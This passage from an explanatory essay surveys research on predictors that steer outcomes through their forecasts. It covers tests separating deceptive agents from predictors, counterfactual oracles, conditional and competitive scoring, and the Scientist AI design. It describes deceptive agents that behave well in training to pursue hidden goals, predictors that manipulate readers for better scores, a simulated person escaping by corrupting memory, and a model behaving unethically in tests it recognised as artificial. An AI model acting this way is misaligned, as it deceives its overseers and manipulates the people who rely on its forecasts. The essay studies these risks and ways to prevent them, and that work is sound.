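In *Agents vs predictors: concrete differentiating factors*, Hubinger compares two systems that might behave identically. One is a deceptive agent, which has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. The other is a predictor that outputs whatever it predicts a deceptive agent would do in its position. He considers both dangerous but expects the predictor to be easier to detect and control.

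In one of Hubinger's tests, researchers show both systems convincing proof that most deceptive agents from similar training end up with a certain goal. The agent keeps its existing goal, but the predictor changes its output because it now expects the agent it is predicting to have the other goal. Researchers can't yet observe such goals directly, so Hubinger suggests a milder version in which they tell a helpful system what most helpful AI systems do. This should change a predictor's output more than an agent's, though an agent's should change a little too, since what other helpful systems do is evidence about what is helpful. The test can therefore rank systems but can't classify a system tested alone, and it fails if the system doesn't believe the information.

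Another test sets a trap that invites the system to misbehave in what looks like real use. Suppose that 99% of deceptive agents would recognise the trap. If the system is a single deceptive agent, there is a 99% chance that it never misbehaves in the test, however often the researchers repeat it. A predictor represents the whole range of possible agents, so about 1% of its outputs should show misbehaviour. With 300 independent samples, the researchers would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such output.

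Hubinger credits the easiest test to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez. The test is to fill a system's prompt with examples of its own bad behaviour. A well-meaning agent should still behave well, but a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad agent and continue the bad behaviour.

These tests check whether a goal belongs to the system or to a character the system is predicting. They might not detect a predictor that steers. The newspaper's system could respond to new information and represent a range of possible outcomes, as a predictor should, and still print 100% because of how that forecast would affect depositors.

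Questions with known reaction functions would be better for that purpose. In the earlier example, f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, the only honest forecast is 60% and the score-maximising one is 100%. A system that knows how people will respond and consistently answers 100% is probably choosing forecasts for their effects. The regulator case can then separate a myopic chooser, which gives 10%, from a planner, which gives 40%. Neither question would show how a system picks among several honest forecasts. To test that, the researchers would have to vary which honest forecast scores best and see whether the system's answer changes with it.

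### An agent among the predictor's hypotheses

A predictor with no goal of its own might still contain something that has one, such as Kosoy's agent-like hypothesis, which forecasts accurately until it has enough influence to do harm. Free riders don't stop this agent while it waits, because it loses no accuracy by waiting.

Accuracy alone wouldn't give the agent much influence, though. Under Bayes's theorem, two hypotheses that make the same forecasts keep the same relative weight forever. If the agent takes 20 more bits to describe than a plain predictor that makes the same forecasts, it starts with about a millionth of the plain predictor's weight and stays there. To gain control, it has to forecast better than every simpler hypothesis.

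*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a reason to think that a predictor might become a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses actions by their results. Such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb, so the model that best predicts varied data may well be one. A commenter objected that this argument assumes an agent already trapped in a box and told to make its predictions match reality, whereas developers actually fit a model to past observations and extrapolate.

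Byrnes had a similar disagreement with a commenter in 2021. The commenter expected deceptive agents to appear because they are simple, even if training doesn't reward deception. Byrnes replied that predicting recorded data requires no plans for acting in the world, so a model that can't make such plans should be simpler and just as accurate. The commenter answered that the ability to plan may develop automatically alongside abilities that prediction does need, such as modelling the world and searching among strategies. Byrnes disagreed but was not very certain, and neither offered a measurement.

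Byrnes also described how an agent could emerge from a predictor's model of a person. Some people suspect that they live in a computer simulation and would try to escape. A predictor that modelled such a person in enough detail might carry out her attempt, for example by accessing its own memory in a pattern that corrupts neighbouring data. Byrnes thought the logic fairly sound but was mildly optimistic, because he was considering a predictor inside a larger AI system that could learn not to run detailed simulations of possible adversaries. A predictor that works alone, like the newspaper's, has no larger system to prevent such simulations.

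### Predictors that act on their predictions

A 2026 essay on LessWrong argues that prediction can become a way of acting. Language models increasingly use tools, so the consequences of their outputs come back to them as input. Dealing with people also leads them to model what people expect of them, and so to model themselves. According to the essay, the resulting predictor acts by predicting its own behaviour, and reduces its prediction error partly by making the world match its predictions.

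The essay defines an action, roughly, as a belief that is more likely to come true because the predictor holds it. A goal is a belief that the predictor expects to come true and that depends on its actions. "I grab that glass of water" describes an action, because believing it makes it happen. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "the sun will rise" is not, because the sun will rise whatever the predictor does.

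The evidence comes from tests in which Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial but behaved unethically anyway. It behaved unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or simulation than for a trap. The essay explains this as prediction, with the model continuing the scene in whatever way seems most coherent. But an agent with stable goals might also play along if it believed the scene was fictional and nothing real was at stake.

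The essay's definition of a goal is also too broad. The newspaper's system expects the bank to survive when it prints 10% and expects a run when it prints 90%, and in both cases the outcome depends on the forecast. By this definition, the system has the goal of saving the bank in the first case and of ruining it in the second, even if only the starting point of its training decided which forecast it would print. If depositors stopped reading the paper, an agent with the goal of ruining the bank would look for another way to do it, whereas a system that had merely settled on 90% would adjust its forecast to the new risk.

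A model that can lower its error by changing the world won't necessarily do so, because training on recorded text rewards it only for adjusting its predictions to fit the text. Reinforcement learning with tools does reward acting on the world, but it rewards whatever the developers score, which is usually success at a task. Such training could make a language model more of an agent without making predictable outcomes its goal.

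## Can the question or the scoring leave nothing to steer with?

Some researchers try to prevent steering by changing a predictor's question, its scoring or the form of its answer, so that one of the six steps no longer holds. These methods don't require knowing what goes on inside the predictor. Offline training removes the feedback step, but only while the predictor learns entirely from old records.

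### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, a predictor that can learn from new events without feedback. At the newspaper, the predictor would write a forecast each week, and a random device would have a 5% chance of locking it away until the week is over. If the forecast is locked away, the developers score it against what happened at the bank. Otherwise, the paper prints it and the predictor gets a fixed score, whatever happens.

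Let q₀ be the chance of a run when nobody has seen a forecast, and c the fixed score. A forecast of p then has an expected score of

0.05 × S(p, q₀) + 0.95 × c.

The forecast affects only the first term, which covers the case where nobody has read it, so under any strictly proper rule the predictor does best by reporting q₀. A printed forecast of 90% could still cause a panic, but the predictor would gain nothing from the panic.

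The design leaves less training data, since the predictor learns from only one week in twenty. It also assumes that depositors ignore the missing forecast. If they took it as a bad sign, q₀ would measure their reaction to the gap. And if a rival newspaper printed an identical system's forecast during a locked week, depositors would react to that figure and the feedback would return.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) warns that a model trained only on historical data might start to exploit its influence once it has some. The random lock has an advantage over such offline training because the counterfactual oracle can't tell a locked week from a printed one when it answers, and so faces the same question in training and in use. If it could tell the difference, all its printed forecasts would earn the same score, and training would do nothing to keep those forecasts honest.

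Heitzig objects to asking the oracle what would happen if nobody learned its answer. The person who asks is about to learn it, so the answer describes a world she is not in. In Chan's election, a counterfactual oracle would report the candidate's 90% chance of winning if no forecast were published, and publishing that figure would lower the chance to about 64%. Heitzig adds that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so he would rather keep that influence and remove something else.

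How much the objection matters depends on what the reader wants to know. In the levee town, the oracle's forecast of 80% would lead people to reinforce the levee. The forecast would be wrong about the town's future but useful as a warning. It would also be incomplete, because the town would have to work out what reinforcing the levee would achieve.

### A separate forecast for each action

A *conditional forecast* gives one probability for each action the reader might take. In the levee example, it would be 80% if the town does nothing and 20% if it reinforces the levee. Both figures stay correct however the town responds, whereas no single figure was correct in that example.

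Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain when this works. They call an outcome *forecast-invariant* if, once we know the action, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome's probability. With F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome, the condition is

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

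The expression do(F) means that someone issues the forecast F, so the effects of issuing it are included. One of the paper's examples works like the levee. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of widespread Covid-19 is above 50%, and distancing always prevents it. If officials instead read a separate forecast for each possible decision, they choose distancing, and the forecast for distancing comes true.

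Suppose we know only which variables can affect which, and that the forecast influences the action. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the action, and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome.

The bank example fails this test. A regulator could ask for the risk of a run with and without a cap on withdrawals, but depositors read the same newspaper, and an alarming forecast would frighten them whatever the regulator did. The predictor could condition on the depositors' behaviour as well, but its forecast would then be that the bank will suffer a run if most depositors withdraw their money, which is already obvious. The method suits a single reader or a small group with a short list of options, so it might work for the regulator if she kept the forecast private.

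### The forecast that nobody can check

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to lie, because developers can check only the forecast for the action someone took. In an example Hudson takes from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, one action leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. The decision maker always takes whichever looks better and scores the predictor by the logarithmic rule.

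If the predictor is honest, she takes the first action, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, she takes the second instead and never finds out that the claim was false. Its honest forecast of 25% for the second action has a higher expected score, −0.56, because the outcome is more predictable.

Forecast-invariance can't prevent this, because it stops the forecast from affecting the outcome of a given action but not from influencing which action she takes. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule solves the problem if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

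Hudson describes two older remedies. In the first, the decision maker sometimes acts at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but she must then be willing to take terrible actions occasionally. In the second, she rewards the predictor according to how good the outcome is for her. This requires her to write down her values, and it gives the predictor a stake in the outcome, which a pure predictor is not supposed to have.

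Hudson's main example of the problem is an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The table shows what each report leads to and its expected score under the quadratic rule. In the last two rows, the hospital chooses whichever treatment appears to have the lower risk.

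| The predictor's report | Extra care? | True risk of death | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single forecast of 70% | No | 90% | 0.74 |
| A single forecast just above 70% | Yes | 20% | 0.18 |
| 90% without extra care, 20% with it | Yes | 20% | 0.68 |
| 90% without extra care, 95% with it | No | 90% | 0.82 |

A single forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which makes the forecast badly wrong. The best-scoring single forecast is therefore exactly 70%, the highest that leaves the patient without extra care. Conditional forecasts make an honest answer possible, but the predictor scores better by claiming that extra care is harmful. With either kind of forecast, the best-scoring report leaves the patient with a 90% risk of death.

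### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors and score each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. With two predictors and the quadratic rule, the first one's expected score is

S(p₁, q) − S(p₂, q) = 2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)².

Both scores include the part of the quadratic score that measures how predictable the event is, so that part cancels. A predictor no longer gains from a patient who is almost certain to die.

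The hospital also needs a rule for combining the reports. In Hudson's main version, it considers only the most favourable forecast for each treatment and chooses the treatment whose forecast is best. Suppose both predictors report a 95% risk under extra care. The hospital withholds extra care, and both score zero. If one predictor switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital gives extra care, and that predictor's expected score rises to 1.125 while its rival's falls.

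Understating the risk fails too. If both predictors claim that the risk without extra care is 10%, the hospital doesn't give extra care. Either predictor can then gain 1.28 by reporting the true 90%, because the hospital still follows the rival's lower figure and proves it wrong.

Hudson proves that honest reporting by every predictor is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities. Forecasts for the other actions may still be somewhat wrong, but not so wrong that a rival could gain by exposing them. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives the guarantee, so developers would have to build it in deliberately.

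Competition removes the selection step only when each forecast already specifies the action. Otherwise, a predictor can win by making its rival wrong. Suppose a newspaper prints the average of two predictors' figures, and both report 90%. If one switches to 0%, the paper prints 45% and the risk of a run becomes about 41%. The predictor that switched is then off by 41 points and its rival by 49, so the one that switched scores better.

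Even with conditional forecasts, a predictor can influence the outcome if an action is loosely described. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant she would enjoy most but not which dish. A predictor could put her off the food so that she orders something cheap. She could instead list every dish at every restaurant, and Hudson shows that she wouldn't need to compare them all. She can divide the list in half, ask the competing predictors about each half, keep the better half and repeat. About ten rounds are enough for a thousand options.

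The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which no real predictor does. Hudson tested competition without that assumption in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user usually chose the actions that looked best to her. Hudson trained the predictors with gradients that included their effect on her choice, so the training directly rewarded manipulation.

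Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions she took, because they influenced her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from that model removed more of the manipulation, and faster, than training the model with no reward for influence.

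Boeken and colleagues propose another way to stop rewarding predictability, one that needs no rival. They score a forecast by an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. For a yes-or-no event, developers can estimate this gap from two outcomes. Suppose the newspaper prints the same p for two independent banks, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a run and 0 otherwise. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has an average of (p − q)², the squared gap between the forecast and the probability q of a run that it brings about.

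If the developers use this product as a penalty, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an average penalty of zero. A forecast of 100% has an average penalty of about 0.003, so exaggerating no longer improves the score, although it would take many banks to detect so small a difference. Because the three honest forecasts tie, something other than the score has to determine which one the newspaper prints.

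### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's proposal removes the oracle's choice among self-consistent forecasts. His oracle reports a set of probabilities and follows a rule that determines the whole set. In his start-up example, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 80% and 90%, and an oracle that picked one would be deciding the founder's future on grounds that were not in her question.

If the only requirement is that the true chance fall somewhere in the announced set, the oracle still has to choose, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet it. The full range from 0 to 100% also meets the requirement but gives the founder no information.

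Heitzig therefore sets a stricter requirement. The founder may pick any part of the announced set and act as if the oracle had announced only that part. The announced set must contain exactly the chances of success that could result. His oracle reports the smallest set that meets this requirement, one contained in every other set that does. He calls it the *least fixed point*.

The oracle builds the set by starting with no answer and adding only what it has to. In Heitzig's version of the example, the founder has a 40% chance if the oracle declines to answer, so 40% goes into the set. If she hears 40%, her chance falls to about 31%, so the oracle adds that too. If she then hears both figures, her chance is about 27%, or about 23% if she acts only on the 31%. The oracle adds these two figures as well and continues until no new ones appear.

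The result contains every value from 10% to about 26% and some isolated values up to 40%, but not 80% or 90%. The founder's chance without an answer is below 80%, the tipping point between the two stable forecasts, so the process moves down towards 10%.

Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that starts with every self-consistent forecast in the set. In this example, it gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. He assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder, so her chance after hearing this range is about 41%, almost the same as if the oracle had declined to answer.

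The answer is simpler if the oracle reports only unbroken ranges. Suppose a higher forecast never lowers the founder's chance, and a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the figures within it. The answer then runs from her chance without a forecast, 10%, to the value she would reach by asking repeatedly, 40%. The founder in Heitzig's worked example breaks the second condition because ambiguity unsettles her, which is why her set is so irregular.

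A smallest set exists even where no single correct forecast does. Enlarging a set can only add ways to read it, so the set of reactions that the oracle has to include never shrinks, and the Knaster-Tarski theorem then guarantees a smallest solution. The reaction function need not be continuous. If the levee town reinforces whenever an announced set includes a figure of 50% or more, the smallest set contains just 20% and 80%. A conditional forecast gives the same two numbers but also shows which one goes with reinforcing.

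The rule leaves the predictor nothing to choose, but the result depends heavily on what happens without a forecast. If the bank's risk without a forecast is 10%, the predictor reports just that figure. If depositors are already nervous and that risk is 65%, it reports a range from 65% to 90%, although a forecast of 10% would also have been accurate and would probably have saved the bank.

Developers would also have to train the oracle to estimate how people would react to every set it might announce. Rewarding the set directly is difficult because the full range is never wrong, so the score would also have to reward narrower sets. Heitzig notes that proper scoring rules are hard to construct for set-valued forecasts. He instead has a neural network predict the chance of success after each possible announcement, and a separate program uses these predictions to build the set. The developers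 score only the single probability the network gave for the announcement the oracle actually made.

This brings back the problem of the untested forecast, because only the published set has an outcome. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to all the other sets as an open question. He requires that training never adjust the network according to which set the program settled on, which blocks one reward for influence. But if developers kept whichever network had the best live record, they could still favour one whose errors about unpublished sets happened to lead to predictable outcomes.

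### The Scientist AI programme

Heitzig intends his rule as a possible part of the Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a system that explains the world from observations and has no goals of its own. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of actions available. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

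As part of the design, developers would label most human-written text in the training data as something that someone said, because it contains people's goals and mistakes. For example, the system would learn that a flat-earth society made a claim in a certain year, and would separately estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from picking up human goals by imitation.

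The design deals with influence by changing the question. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask how likely an event would be if the predictor answered q, for many values of q, so the predictor in effect reports the reaction function. Heitzig cites them among those who ask counterfactual questions, but his objection to deleted answers doesn't apply because this question includes the reader's reaction. Unlike a self-unaware system, the predictor has to represent its own published answers.

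Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests creating small, artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

A separate program, the Scaffold, then decides what to publish. It looks for values of q that would still be correct after publication. If there are several, it chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. If no value would be correct, it can publish one with the smallest error. In the levee town that is 50%, which is wrong by 30 points.

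Bengio and colleagues allow, as one criterion, choosing the forecast with the least predicted harm. At the bank, the Scaffold would then publish 10%, even if depositors were already nervous, whereas Heitzig's rule would report 65% to 90%. The harm criterion openly steers the bank towards an outcome that people chose. Heitzig's rule avoids such a preference but may leave the bank in trouble. Using it would also require changing the design, because the Scaffold publishes a single output.

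### What the Scientist AI papers prove

Bengio and colleagues define the predictor's target as the probabilities that follow by Bayes's theorem from a fixed dataset and a fixed starting assumption. Their proposal bars developers from rewarding, ranking or selecting predictors by the consequences of their answers, which rules out choosing among saved versions by their accuracy after release. This removes the feedback step within one training run. Later outcomes may still enter the next predictor's training data, so a forecast can influence what that predictor learns.

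Bengio and colleagues also define *consequence-invariance*, a mathematical version of having no preference about the future. Roughly, if two possible futures are mirror images and equally likely beforehand, exchanging them should leave the predictor's forecasts unchanged. They prove that the ideal Bayesian target has this property.

In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and if the predictor forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the marker toward +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was below +5 and 25% whenever it was above. Mirror symmetry rules this out, because a predictor that forecasts 75% at +3 must forecast 25% at −3, which pushes the marker away from +5.

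Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the same symmetry allows a predictor to push the marker towards zero from both sides. It would also allow forecasts of 75% everywhere to the right of zero and 25% everywhere to the left. Those forecasts make each step more predictable than a forecast of 50% would, so this symmetry alone does not rule out a preference for predictable outcomes, though other symmetries might. Bengio and colleagues also say that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour and that its exact relation to the ban on rewarding consequences needs more work.

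Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by their distance from the ideal target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The probability is then at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

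The theorem assumes that C is limited. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards consequences, and that R should be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Critics could challenge either claim, particularly if training favoured some capability that dangerous predictors happened to share. The theorem also does not cover misuse or interactions between predictors.

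The argument about coordinated errors offers little protection in the bank example, where a single published forecast can cause a run and an honest forecast of 90% is not an error. For such cases, the design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the odds of harm too far above what they would be without it. If the risk of a run is 10% without a forecast and 90% with one, publishing the forecast multiplies the odds by 81, so a guardrail would probably block it. But the guardrail relies on a predictor of the same kind to estimate the risk of panic, so it protects the bank only if that estimate is accurate.
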